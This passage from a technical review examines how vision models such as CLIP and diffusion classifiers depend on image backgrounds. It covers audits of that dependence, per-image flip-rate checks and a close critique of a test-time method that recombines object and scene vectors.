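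Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how well a scene suits an object using pointwise mutual information, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Detectors did best near zero, the value expected by chance. They did worse in unusual scenes and, to a lesser extent, in highly typical ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a pasted object may clash with the lighting or layout that a detector has learned from typical scenes. But the same pattern appeared in unedited photographs, so pasting can't be the whole explanation. Typical scenes may also be more crowded, with smaller or partly hidden objects.

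Many methods that crop or mask an image start with a detector, so these results matter for them. If the detector misses objects in unfamiliar scenes, the correction will fail where it is most needed. But the five detectors tested can only detect a fixed list of classes, so the effect could be smaller or larger for the text-guided detectors that these methods tend to use.

### Classifiers built from image generators

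A diffusion model generates pictures by learning to remove noise, and it can also classify them. The program adds noise to a compressed version of the picture, and the model tries to predict that noise once for each class prompt. The prompt with the smallest average error wins:

predicted class = argmin_k E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_k)‖² ]

Here ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy picture at noise level t, c_k the prompt for class k and ε_θ the model's prediction. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an openly released version of CLIP with the same text encoder. The study tested 525 pictures from 20 ImageNet classes under each of six conditions.

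| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Generated from a caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| None | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell by 14.7 points with altered colours and 19.1 with altered textures. Fathi and colleagues write that the OpenCLIP baseline lost about 2 points, but their table shows losses of 5.5 and 7.4. OpenCLIP wasn't clearly more robust when judged by the relative increase in its error rate. Altered textures roughly quadrupled that rate, from 2.5% to 9.9%, and roughly tripled the diffusion classifier's, from 8.6% to 27.6%.

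The models differed most clearly on images with no background, where OpenCLIP lost 0.4 points and the diffusion classifier lost 10.1. Fathi and colleagues attribute the diffusion classifier's weakness to its scoring rule, which adds up errors over the whole picture, including the background. They found more error in the background than on the object at every noise level. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because background error that is the same for every prompt cancels out when the classifier compares prompts, so it doesn't affect the answer.

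### Why some models seem indifferent to the background

An earlier audit reached nearly the opposite conclusion about models related to CLIP. In *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models*, Schiappa, Claypoole and colleagues (2023) tested ten models, including CLIP, BLIP-2 and SigLIP, on COCO photographs. They replaced the background with black, grey, noise or a random scene, keeping all the labelled objects in one test and only one object in another. Most models did about as well as before, and removing everything around a single object often improved their scores. Large fixtures such as ovens and sinks were among the exceptions.

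The tasks explain part of the difference. Schiappa and colleagues tested which of up to 80 everyday objects a model could identify in a picture. A strange landscape behind a bus seldom makes another of these objects seem more likely, especially because they excluded backgrounds that contained any of the 80. Waterbirds has only two possible answers, and each background favours one of them. The version that kept all the labelled objects also kept much of the context, since a fork and a plate can still help identify a dining table.

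Schiappa and colleagues report relative robustness, which is the score after the edit divided by the score before it. The score is mean average precision, which measures how consistently correct matches rank above incorrect ones. Averages of this kind can hide changes that cancel out. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and a new background corrects 100 of its mistakes but causes 100 others, the ratio of accuracies is exactly 1, although at least 20% of the predictions have changed.

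The OpenCLIP results in the diffusion audit are compatible with both findings, because removing the background did almost no harm while conflicting colours and textures did some. A model can be insensitive to losing the background but still be affected by a misleading one. Schiappa and colleagues interpret insensitivity as a weakness because it suggests that the models lack knowledge of where objects belong, but someone trying to avoid shortcuts would welcome the same result.

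### Which part of the picture CLIP uses

Lower accuracy on unusual backgrounds doesn't prove that the background caused the errors. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, try to separate the causes by hiding parts of the picture inside CLIP. Like Test-Time Reasoning, their method groups similar image patches into clusters. It then hides one cluster at a time by blocking attention to its patches in every layer, so the rest of the network can't draw information from them. A cluster's importance is measured by how much hiding it lowers the similarity between the picture and a class prompt.

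They compared the resulting importance maps with outlines of the object and called an error background-driven if the map for the wrong answer lay mostly on the background. On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of animals on common backgrounds and 46.6% on rare ones. But only 6.2% of the errors on common backgrounds and 7.3% of those on rare ones were background-driven, while about 60% were confusions between similar animals. By this count, background-driven errors explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap.

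By contrast, a little under half of the gap disappeared when Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey. They used a different version of CLIP, but the methods also measure different things. The importance map explains the similarity to one class, whereas the prediction depends on which class is more similar.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a jaguar's body adds 0.20 to the score for "jaguar" and 0.19 to the score for "cheetah", while the surrounding grassland adds 0.01 to "jaguar" and 0.03 to "cheetah". The model classifies the image as "cheetah", by 0.22 to 0.21. The map would highlight the animal because most of the "cheetah" score comes from it, but without the grassland the model would have chosen "jaguar". Agarwal and colleagues may therefore undercount errors that the background caused.

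Results on their own dataset, COVAR, support the same conclusion. They used an image-editing model to put 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes into 20 new scenes, making 33,000 images. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.8 points, but only 15.6% of its errors on these images (about 7.5% of the images) were background-driven. Either the maps missed much of the background's influence or the editing model also changed the objects.

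Accuracy losses varied widely around the average, from almost none for some classes to more than 50 points for others. *Concept Regions Matter* reports broadly similar patterns across versions of CLIP, with exceptions such as one class whose accuracy fell by about 20% for ViT-B/16 and 80% for ViT-B/32.

Agarwal and colleagues also changed the size, viewpoint and orientation of the objects and tested 18 models. The best scored 65.2% with new backgrounds alone and 39.3% when the size changed as well. Size changes roughly doubled the background-driven share of errors for most models. This agrees with Meivar and Avidan's finding that models depend most on context when objects are small.

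### Background bias inside the network

An audit can examine a network's internal representation as well as its final answer. A concept embedding is a direction in that representation that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "boat". Researchers find the direction for "boat" by training a simple linear classifier to mark where boats appear in example pictures, using only the network's activations. If the examples usually show boats on water, the direction may partly represent water.

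Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested post-hoc concept embeddings in seven networks with 20 concepts from one dataset and 50 from another. They replaced backgrounds with photographs, mosaics of several photographs or generated scenes, then measured how well the area marked by each embedding overlapped with the object's true outline.

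Engine rooms were the hardest setting. Overlap for boats was 38% lower there than on an average background, and 21% higher on open land. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn of consistently poor results on roads, which could matter for driving, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the first dataset, road scenes lowered the overlap for 15 of 20 concepts with one method of finding the embeddings, but for only 11 with another, and the largest drop was about 11%.

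Some apparent biases may be labelling errors. Embeddings scored poorly on potted plants in front of botanical gardens, but an embedding that marked the real plants in the garden would lose points for it. Training the embeddings on randomised backgrounds made them more robust, and one round of replacements was enough for useful results. This suggests that part of the bias came from the example pictures and not from the network. Methods that separate object and scene inside a model can have the same problem.

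### Multimodal chat models

Chat models that accept images can be audited in the same way, with a question instead of a list of class prompts. Li describes ORIC, a benchmark of questions about COCO photographs in which the objects and their context don't match. Zhou and colleagues tested video models on a similar conflict and found that InternVL3 often chose the action suggested by the setting.

For a chat model, the auditor also has to keep the wording of the question the same across scenes, because similar instructions had quite different effects in those tests. If the model samples its answers at random, some will change even when the picture doesn't, so the auditor should also repeat the question with the original picture.

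### Turning an audit into a check on one picture

An audit measures average behaviour over many pictures, but the same procedure can check a single prediction. The program classifies the original picture, puts the object into n new scenes and classifies each one. If k of the new labels differ from the original, the estimated flip rate is k/n. The program can then accept the original label, return no label, or refer the picture to a person.

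Suppose the label changes in 6 of 20 scenes, so the flip rate is 30%. With so few scenes, this estimate is rough. If the scenes are independent draws from the context pool, the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, gives the range of plausible flip rates:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.30, n = 20 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval for the share of scenes where the label flips runs from about 15% to 52%. The upper limit is 16% with no flips in 20 scenes and 24% with one. A rule that accepts a label only if the upper limit is below 20% would therefore reject a label with even one flip in 20 scenes.

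Scenes are often not independent. If the 20 scenes are four photographs from each of five places, a label that changes in one photograph of a lake will probably change in the other three. With a correlation of 0.5 between photographs of the same place, 20 scenes provide about as much information as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent ones. The interval for a 30% flip rate then widens to about 10–63%. Adding new places would narrow it more than adding photographs of the same places.

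The interval also applies only to the pool the scenes were drawn from. The flip rate on random scenes is an estimate of how often an ordinary change of background would alter the label, and scenes selected to fool the model will give a much higher rate. Xiao and colleagues could fool a network on 87.5% of objects, so a rule that rejected a label whenever any background flipped it would reject most labels after a long enough search.

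A useful control is to paste the object back onto its original background. If the predicted label changes, the editing may be causing the changes on other backgrounds too. Small changes in framing can also change the label, as Saranrittichai and colleagues showed with random crops.

Checking 20 scenes requires 21 classifications instead of one, plus the computation needed to find the object and edit the images. The classifications take little compute with CLIP. A diffusion classifier that compares 20 classes at 50 noise levels needs 1,000 noise predictions per image, or 21,000 for the whole check. A program could also average the classification results across the images to produce a corrected answer.

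### How a flip relates to an error

The flip rate is not the probability that the label is wrong, as the gull mistaken for a pigeon in every scene showed. If most of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal are confusions between similar animals, many of them would persist when the background changes. A detector that misses an object in every scene also gives the same result each time. And if every scene in the pool shows water, a model that relies on water may never change its answer.

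A prediction can also flip when the original one was correct. For about 35% of the ImageNet-9 pictures, the network that Xiao and colleagues trained on the originals classified the full picture correctly but was wrong when the object had a random background. The original background caused an error much less often. On ordinary photographs like these, a flip is therefore more likely to mean that the new picture lost useful context or added misleading context than that the original prediction was wrong. A flip is much better evidence of an error for land birds on water, which CLIP classifies correctly only about half the time.

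The size of a change in the model's score is also not conclusive. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) shows this by revealing two versions of a picture step by step, starting from a blank image, and comparing the model's scores for them at each step. It counts differences in the same direction as the final difference as evidence, and differences in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the two complete pictures receive nearly the same score, it counts any earlier differences as fragility.

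In an audit of 72 models on ImageNet-9, You compared cases with almost the same total response but different behaviour in separate tests. The largest of the three components matched the observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases. The size of the total response alone matched it in 35.0%, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Revealing the pictures in a different way raised the total response by nearly 80% but barely changed the evidence component. These categories describe how a model responds but can't show which of its answers is correct.

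Choosing a threshold requires labelled pictures from the setting where the model will be used. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and that a threshold flags 60 of the wrong ones and 135 of the 900 correct ones. People would have to review 195 pictures, of which 31% would be errors. Among the 805 accepted predictions, 40 would still be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 10% to 5%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed error does.

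## Experiments that recombine object and scene inside CLIP

Checking one prediction against 20 new scenes by editing the picture takes 20 edits and 20 more passes through the classifier, and each edit can damage the object. Instead of editing pictures, Peng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) estimate the object's vector from a single pass through CLIP, blend it with vectors of other scenes, and score the blends. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy by 16 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and the source of the scenes, but it lowered accuracy on many pictures with ordinary backgrounds.

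### Four parts of an image's vector

Peng and colleagues write CLIP's vector for an image as a sum:

f(image) = e(x) + e(z) + r(x, z) + η

The first two parts represent the object x and the scene z. The interaction r(x, z) is what the combination adds beyond the separate contributions of x and z, and the remainder η covers what is specific to the individual photograph. CLIP's score for a class is the dot product of the image embedding and the prompt's vector, so it splits into the same four parts. If the interaction is weak, CLIP recognises a land bird on a lake only when the bird's contribution towards "land bird" is larger than the lake's contribution towards "waterbird".

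The paper also argues that CLIP's training strengthens the interaction for common pairs. Training raises the score of an image's own caption relative to the other captions in the batch. For an albatross at sea, the hardest wrong captions describe an albatross elsewhere or another bird at sea. Each of these shares the object or the scene with the right caption, so the interaction helps to tell them apart. According to the paper, each training step moves the image's interaction part in the direction

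r_t(x, z) − a₁ r_t(x, z′) − a₂ r_t(x′, z)

where r_t is the interaction part of a caption's vector and a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities the model gives the two wrong captions. For a common pair both are small, so the first term dominates.

This formula omits a factor. In the standard contrastive loss, the pull towards the right caption is multiplied by one minus the probability that the model already gives that caption. When the wrong captions get little weight, the right one usually has most of it, so the pull is close to zero. A familiar pair therefore gets a weak pull at each step. The conclusion may still hold, because familiar pairs come up in many more steps.

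On COCO-GB, the gap between CLIP's accuracy for women and for men varies with the object beside them. The gap correlates with the pointwise mutual information between that object and gender. This fits the argument, although pictures with different objects may also differ in other ways.

The method deliberately keeps the interaction between object and scene in the original image. But *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) found attention states in CLIP that encode the association between bird and background, rather than the background alone. Subtracting a background-only score would leave that association in place.

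### Estimating the two vectors from patches

CLIP's vision transformer gathers information from an image's patches into an extra vector, the class token, whose final state becomes the image's vector. Each layer adds its output to the class token, so the final state is a sum of contributions. Peng and colleagues split the attention layers' contributions by patch, following *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023). Adding up patch j's contributions over all layers and attention heads gives one vector, v_j.

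To check that the attention layers matter most, they replaced different contributions with their batch averages. Replacing the attention layers' own contributions reduced ImageNet accuracy to between 0.03% and 0.18%, about the level of guessing. Replacing those of the initial class token and the other layers reduced it by only 0.9 to 1.5 points.

Next, the method uses the logistic function to turn the similarity between each patch's v_j and each class prompt into a probability. A patch's background probability is one minus its highest class probability. The method then averages the patches whose probability exceeds a threshold, usually about 0.3, and rescales each average to length one. It computes one average to represent the background and five to represent the object, one for each of the five classes that CLIP ranks highest.

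With a threshold of 0.3 on both sides, any patch whose highest class probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 counts as both object and background. Bird patches can then enter the background vector, and subtracting the background's score removes some of the evidence for the bird. The probabilities also depend on how the similarities are scaled. A raw similarity of 0.2 becomes a probability of 0.55, but if it is first multiplied by 100, as CLIP does before computing class probabilities, it becomes practically 1. Peng and colleagues normalise the scores, but their formulas omit the scaling factor.

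Another difficulty is that the method uses the class prompts to identify object patches. CLIP associates "waterbird" with water, so a patch of lake may pass the threshold for "waterbird" and be included in that class's object vector. In attention maps for selected NICO pictures, the object vector does cover the object more completely than CLIP's own vector. The paper also proves that its average of the background patches' vectors is optimal, meaning that no other single vector has a smaller mean squared distance from them. This is true of any average and doesn't show that the patches were sorted correctly.

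### New scenes and the final score

The new scenes come from one of three context pools:

- **Photographs.** Peng and colleagues chose 16 kinds of scene from Places for each test set and drew 50 photographs of each, for a pool of 800.
- **The batch.** The method uses the background vectors of the other test images in the same batch.
- **Written descriptions.** A language model wrote 400 one-sentence descriptions, such as "A misty floodplain near a gravel path on a rainy day", and CLIP's text encoder turned them into vectors.

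A filter favours scenes whose vectors resemble neither the object nor the original background. The method then blends each chosen scene with the object's vector:

blend = α × object + (1 − α) × scene

Values of α between 0.5 and 0.7 worked best. The method rescales the blend to length one, scores it against the class prompt, and subtracts the new scene's own score. The average of these differences over all chosen scenes is the simulated effect for that class.

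The final score combines this with the direct effect, which is the original image's score minus its background's score:

final = (1 − λ) × direct effect + λ × simulated effect

Here is an example with invented numbers for a land bird on a lake, with λ = 0.7.

| Step | Land bird | Waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Its background alone | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Direct effect | 0.06 | 0.03 |
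| Blends, on average | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| New scenes alone, on average | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Simulated effect | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Final score | 0.067 | 0.023 |

The land bird's final score is 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.067. Unmodified CLIP would predict "waterbird", with a score of 0.26 against 0.24 for "land bird". Subtracting the background changes the prediction to "land bird", and the simulated scenes then widen the margin.

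When a task has more than five classes, the method scores those outside the top five by their direct effects alone, so it compares two kinds of score. For example, if the leading class has a direct effect of 0.06 and a simulated effect of 0.03, its final score is 0.039, and a sixth-ranked class with a direct effect of 0.05 would score higher.

### What a blend can represent

A real composite passes through the whole network, which can respond to the combination of this bird and that forest. A blend is only a weighted sum of two finished vectors, so it contains no new interaction between them. Before rescaling, its score is α times the object's score plus (1 − α) times the scene's score. Subtracting the scene's score leaves

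α × (object's score − scene's score)

When scores are averaged over the pool, the new scenes affect the result only through their mean score for each class, so two hundred scenes would give the same answer as one scene with the same mean scores. Rescaling complicates this slightly, because the length of a blend depends on how similar its object and scene embeddings are.

The formula also subtracts more of the scene's score than the blend contains. With α = 0.6 and a similarity of 0.5 between object and scene, the rescaled blend includes about 46% of the scene's score, but the method normally subtracts 100%. Each new scene therefore lowers the simulated effect for the class it suggests. Suppose a bird scores 0.22 for both classes, and a pool of water scenes scores 0.20 for "land bird" and 0.24 for "waterbird". The simulated effects are about 0.043 and 0.022, so the method favours "land bird"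 solely because of the pool. The choice of scenes in the pool thus affects the result even after the subtraction.

The photograph pool for Waterbirds has eight kinds of watery scene and eight kinds of land, which limits the problem. The paper prints eight of the 400 written descriptions, and all eight mention water or a coast. If the rest are similar, the descriptions should push answers towards "land bird".

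### Results on Waterbirds

This table gives accuracy for each group of birds and each source of scenes.

| Model and scenes | Land bird on land | Land bird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, untreated | 88.5% | 34.6% | 59.0% | 94.4% |
| Photographs | 79.2% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| Batch | 87.3% | 79.0% | 71.8% | 83.5% |
| Written | 90.6% | 82.9% | 65.7% | 79.9% |
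| ViT-B/16, untreated | 95.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 86.0% |
| Photographs | 92.9% | 86.4% | 70.9% | 79.1% |
| Batch | 88.2% | 82.9% | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| Written | 95.3% | 94.4% | 67.1% | 74.0% |
| ViT-L/14, untreated | 95.3% | 52.5% | 71.0% | 92.5% |
| Photographs | 92.8% | 93.1% | 86.8% | 82.1% |
| Batch | 93.8% | 89.0% | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| Written | 95.6% | 94.0% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| ViT-H/14, untreated | 96.3% | 71.7% | 41.3% | 68.9% |
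| Photographs | 93.8% | 93.9% | 73.7% | 63.4% |
| Batch | 92.2% | 92.7% | 74.1% | 67.5% |
| Written | 97.2% | 91.2% | 68.4% | 70.4% |

Accuracy on both unusual pairings of object and scene improved in every case. On ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.6% to between 65.7% and 79.2%. Averaged over the four models, worst-group accuracy rose by 29 points with photographs, 32 with scenes from the batch and 26 with written descriptions.

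Peng and colleagues compare recombination with two other methods that don't change CLIP's weights. One, from Gandelsman and colleagues, switches off attention heads that respond to scenery. The other, PerceptionCLIP, infers the background and then classifies the object given that background. On ViT-L/14, the better of these two reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 80.8 to 85.7% for recombination. The advantage nearly disappears on ViT-H/14, where PerceptionCLIP with detailed prompts reached 66.8% and recombination reached 63.4 to 68.4%.

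With written scenes, land birds did better than waterbirds on every model, by more than 20 points on ViT-B/16. A pool skewed toward water scenes would produce this imbalance, but it can't be the only cause, because the half-and-half photograph pool shows a similar imbalance on ViT-H/14. Written scenes have the highest average accuracy on all four models, but the imbalance raises that average because most of the test images show land birds. With all four groups weighted equally, scenes from the batch do best on the three smaller models, and written scenes lead on ViT-H/14 by only 0.2 points.

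### Losses on familiar pairings

In Peng and colleagues' results, the method usually lowered accuracy on familiar pairings, although they write that it maintains or improves it. Accuracy fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons for waterbirds on water and in 9 for land birds on land. With photographed scenes on ViT-B/32, accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 94.4% to 80.4%. In 5 of the 12 results, the group with the lowest accuracy after correction is a familiar pairing.

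Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often birds appear in unusual settings. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of the two kinds of bird, and 95% of each are in their usual setting. Using photographed scenes with ViT-B/32 would lower accuracy from about 89% to 80%. The method would raise overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the birds were in unusual settings. For ViT-L/14 with scenes from the batch, the losses are much smaller, and the threshold is about 6%.

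One remedy would be to correct only some images, as *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) does for gender and age bias. Doing this for backgrounds would require a signal that separates misleading scenes from helpful ones. A prediction that flips when the background changes is only partial evidence that the original scene was misleading.

### Gender, cars and everyday photographs

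On COCO-GB, untreated ViT-B/16 identified gender correctly for 91.8% of men and 85.6% of women. With written scenes, it did so for 91.0% of men and 91.8% of women, which reduced the gap from 6.2 points to 0.8 and raised overall accuracy from 88.7% to 91.4%. On ViT-B/32, the gap fell from 6.0 points to between 3.0 and 4.8. The two largest models started with gaps of only 1.1 and 1.4 points. If the test has about 1,000 pictures of each gender, as the decimals in the results suggest, the standard error of a gap is about 1.3 points, so these models had little measurable bias to remove.

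UrbanCars gives the weakest results. The figures below are for pictures with a misleading background, in a task with two classes.

| Model | Untreated | Recombination, three pools | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 36.4% | 44.0–50.0% | 52.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 37.2% | 45.6–48.0% | 50.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 32.8% | 34.8–36.0% | 45.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 34.4% | 44.0–47.2% | 49.6% |

Recombination's best accuracy on these pictures was 50%, the same as chance, and it was below 50% in the other 11 cases. On every model, either PerceptionCLIP or switching off attention heads did better, though switching off heads greatly reduced accuracy on familiar pictures. For ViT-B/16, it lowered that accuracy from 82.0% to 58.0%, while recombination raised it to between 86.4% and 89.6%.

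Better handling of misleading backgrounds therefore explains only part of the rise in average accuracy on UrbanCars. With written scenes on ViT-L/14, accuracy rose by 8.0 points on familiar pictures and 3.2 points on pictures with misleading backgrounds, but did not rise on pictures with misleading objects. About 70% of the gain in the average came from pictures without a misleading cue.

Part of the difficulty may be a second cue, the fire hydrant or cow beside the car, which isn't part of the background. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) found that methods using a language model's description of the shortcut do worse on UrbanCars than an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same frozen vectors. Those methods differ from recombination, but recombination's written pool also relies on a language model to predict which surroundings matter.

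On NICO, the worst group for each of the 19 kinds of object is the context in which the model is least accurate. With written scenes, ViT-B/16's accuracy in the worst context rose for 18 kinds and did not change for trains. The median gain was 1.5 points. The largest gain was for buses, from 73.3% to 91.1%, but the percentages imply a group of 45 photographs, so only eight more were classified correctly. Average accuracy for cars fell with all three pools, by 2.8 to 5.6 points. The smaller ViT-B/32 lost accuracy in the worst context for dogs, horses and rats.

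### Which steps produce the gain

Peng and colleagues tested partial versions of the method on Waterbirds. On ViT-B/32, average accuracy was 64.9% for untreated CLIP, 80.0 to 83.7% for the full method, and about 75.5% for the weakest partial version, whichever pool it used. This suggests that the weakest version only subtracts the background's score, since that step doesn't involve the pool. If so, subtraction provides more than half of the gain on this model, and the simulated scenes provide the rest.

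The paper concludes that removing any component makes the results worse. This is true in every comparison, but some differences are tiny. With photographs on ViT-B/32, the best partial version scored 79.92% and the full method 79.96%, a difference of about two pictures out of 5,794. The tests also report only average accuracy, so they don't show which steps helped the worst group or hurt the familiar pairings.

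As a control, Peng and colleagues replaced the scenes with random vectors that had passed the same filter. Accuracy was 0.3 and 1.7 points higher than for untreated CLIP on two models, but 17.3 points lower on ViT-B/16 and 8.0 points lower on ViT-H/14. Random vectors evidently can't replace scenes. But Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, note that natural images occupy only a narrow cone of CLIP's vector space, and a random vector is likely to lie outside it. A stricter control would use photographs of irrelevant places, such as kitchens for the bird task, to test whether the method needs suitable scenes or only vectors similar to those of real images.

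### Averaging edited pictures instead

Peng and colleagues also adapted four standard ways of altering pictures. Mixup blends two whole pictures, CutMix pastes in a piece of another picture, AugMix blends several chains of distortions, and Cutout masks random rectangles. They altered each test picture several times, discarded poor versions and combined the predictions. All figures are for ViT-B/16.

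| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | COCO-GB, gap in points | UrbanCars, misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 77.2% | 50.9% | 6.2 | 37.2% |
| Mixup | 73.9% | 57.1% | 7.4 | 36.8% |
| CutMix | 74.3% | 47.0% | 3.2 | 38.4% |
| AugMix | 72.5% | 52.3% | 1.6 | 30.4% |
| Cutout | 73.3% | 38.2% | 1.2 | 36.4% |
| Recombined, photographs | 86.4% | 70.9% | 2.6 | 45.6% |
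| Recombined, batch | 85.4% | 82.7% | 1.5 | 45.6% |
| Recombined, written | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.8 | 48.0% |

All four methods lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, though Cutout and AugMix narrowed the gender gap more than recombination with photographs did. None of the four is strictly a scene intervention, because they alter the object along with the background or ignore the difference between them. The paper doesn't include the more informative comparison, which would be to cut out the bird, paste it onto the same Places photographs and average CLIP's scores for the composites.

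The paper reports the amount of computation for ALIA, which uses a diffusion model to generate new versions of a picture, but not its accuracy. Classifying one picture with ViT-B/16 takes about 35 billion operations. Recombining it with 100 scenes adds 2 to 3 million operations, or about 0.01%, while using seven pictures from ALIA adds about 1,450 trillion. Peng and colleagues generated 100,000 blends for 1,000 pictures in under three seconds on one graphics processor.

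The operation count for recombination assumes that the patch vectors are already available. Extracting them in the straightforward way would add roughly 3 billion operations for ViT-B/16, or 8%, which is still a small amount of computation.

The paper reports that AugMix adds 3,996 billion operations for seven versions, which looks high because seven more passes through ViT-B/16 take only about 246 billion. Pasting an object onto seven ready-made backgrounds would multiply the computation for classification by about eight, and outlining the object would add more. Recombination clearly takes less computation than that, but the difference is far smaller than the one between recombination and a diffusion model.

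### Knowledge of the test set

The method needs no training or labels, but several of its inputs depend on knowledge of the test set. Peng and colleagues picked the kinds of photographed scene by hand after looking at the backgrounds in each dataset. Their list for Waterbirds includes bamboo forest, broadleaf forest and natural lakes, three of the four kinds of scene Sagawa and colleagues used to build that dataset. The written descriptions were generated from an instruction that names the dataset and says to cover its full range of environments.

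The number of scenes on Waterbirds also varies, from 270 for ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 to 190 for ViT-L/14 and 90 for ViT-H/14. Accuracy first rose with the number of scenes and then declined slightly. Peng and colleagues measured this on Waterbirds itself and describe no separate Waterbirds images for choosing settings. According to their conference checklist, they fixed the random seed and reported the best round. They give no error bars. The 30-point gains are too large for these choices to explain, but differences of one or two points between pools or methods mean little.

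Using scenes from the batch instead of the hand-picked list produced the highest worst-group accuracy on ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, so the gain does not require the list. But half of the Waterbirds test images show land and half show water, so the benchmark supplies a balanced pool. A batch from a single camera beside a lake would supply almost only water scenes. The pool would then count against "waterbird" in every picture, and a picture's label would depend on which others were in its batch.

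Some rival methods need more information about each image than recombination, which needs only a reasonable pool of scenes. *TIE* (2025), for example, shifts an image's vector along directions that describe the shortcut. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) points out that TIE assumes the background label of every test image is known.

### Do objects and scenes add up?

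Blending makes sense only if CLIP's vector for a scene is close to a sum of the vectors of its contents. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested this in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, using generated scenes with two objects. They estimated each object's vector by averaging the vectors of many images that contain it. Sums of these estimates explained 75 to 84% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors, depending on the dataset and on whether the estimates accounted for position. On one dataset, the same figure for an untrained network was 47 to 53%, so part of the agreement comes from how the images are built.

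Uselis and colleagues also edited scenes by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. On one set of simple shapes, a classifier trained on the vectors recognised the new contents 98% of the time. This fell to 86% when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects instead of averages over many scenes. Peng and colleagues have an even harder task, because they estimate both vectors from the patches of one picture. Replacing a background also differs from the object swaps that Uselis and colleagues tested, because a background fills the whole frame and affects how the object looks.

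Zaazou and Thomas tested 300,000 composites of everyday objects on Places scenes. They compared each composite's vector with the sum of its object and background vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP's 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, so roughly a third of the composite's squared length lies outside the direction of the sum. Some of the similarity would remain even if the sum used the wrong object's vector, because all image vectors lie in that narrow cone. The sum is a fair approximation for CLIP, but object and background could still interact substantially.

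Their next experiment supports averaging over scenes. They pasted an object onto more and more random backgrounds and averaged CLIP's vectors for the composites. The average moved closer to the vector for the object's name and further from the vectors for descriptions of backgrounds, and the variance due to the choice of scenes fell in inverse proportion to the number of scenes. The result still includes the vector of an average background. Zaazou and Thomas argue that this vector carries no information about the class, but it can still lie closer to one class prompt than to another and so bias a zero-shot classifier, as a blank fill does.

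They then retrained the encoder to produce these averaged vectors, so their method is not a scene intervention, but it is a useful comparison. Before retraining, their ViT-B/16 had a worst-group accuracy of 51.3% on Waterbirds and an average of 74.5% with equal groups, close to the 50.9% and 74.1% for Peng and colleagues' ViT-B/16. Retraining raised the worst group to 72.1% and the average to 87.3%, without training on the bird task's labels. Recombination reached 67.1 to 82.7% in the worst group and 82.3 to 85.3% on average. It is surprising that blending finished vectors with scenes from the batch can beat a retrained encoder by more than ten points in the worst group, and an independent test would be valuable.

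No published study appears to have rerun the method, although Peng and colleagues link to an implementation. The closest warning in later work is in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of edits to image vectors. *SwordBench* concludes that detecting a concept in a vector is not enough to remove a model's bias, and likewise, finding a background vector that looks right is not enough.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are linear averages, which can lose spatial relations between object and scene. For example, a bird standing in water and a bird flying over it could yield similar pairs of vectors. They also expect smaller gains where suitable scenes are scarce. As next steps, they propose non-linear estimates and a pool that adapts to the picture.

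## Measurements of whether the object survives the edit

Accuracy may fall after a background change because the model lost useful context, the edit damaged the object, or the new picture looks unnatural. Only the first of these causes involves how the model uses the scene.

### How an edit damages the object

A mask that is too small cuts off parts of the object, such as a bird's legs, while one that is too large includes some of the old background. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) compared these two errors while training classifiers on objects pasted onto other backgrounds. Accuracy stayed stable when they expanded the masks but dropped quickly when they shrank them. However, a network can learn during training to ignore a rim of old background, so a model with fixed weights may tolerate large masks less well.

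Even with a perfect outline, a hard cut leaves a visible join. The object may also be the wrong size for its new scene, or lit from the wrong side.

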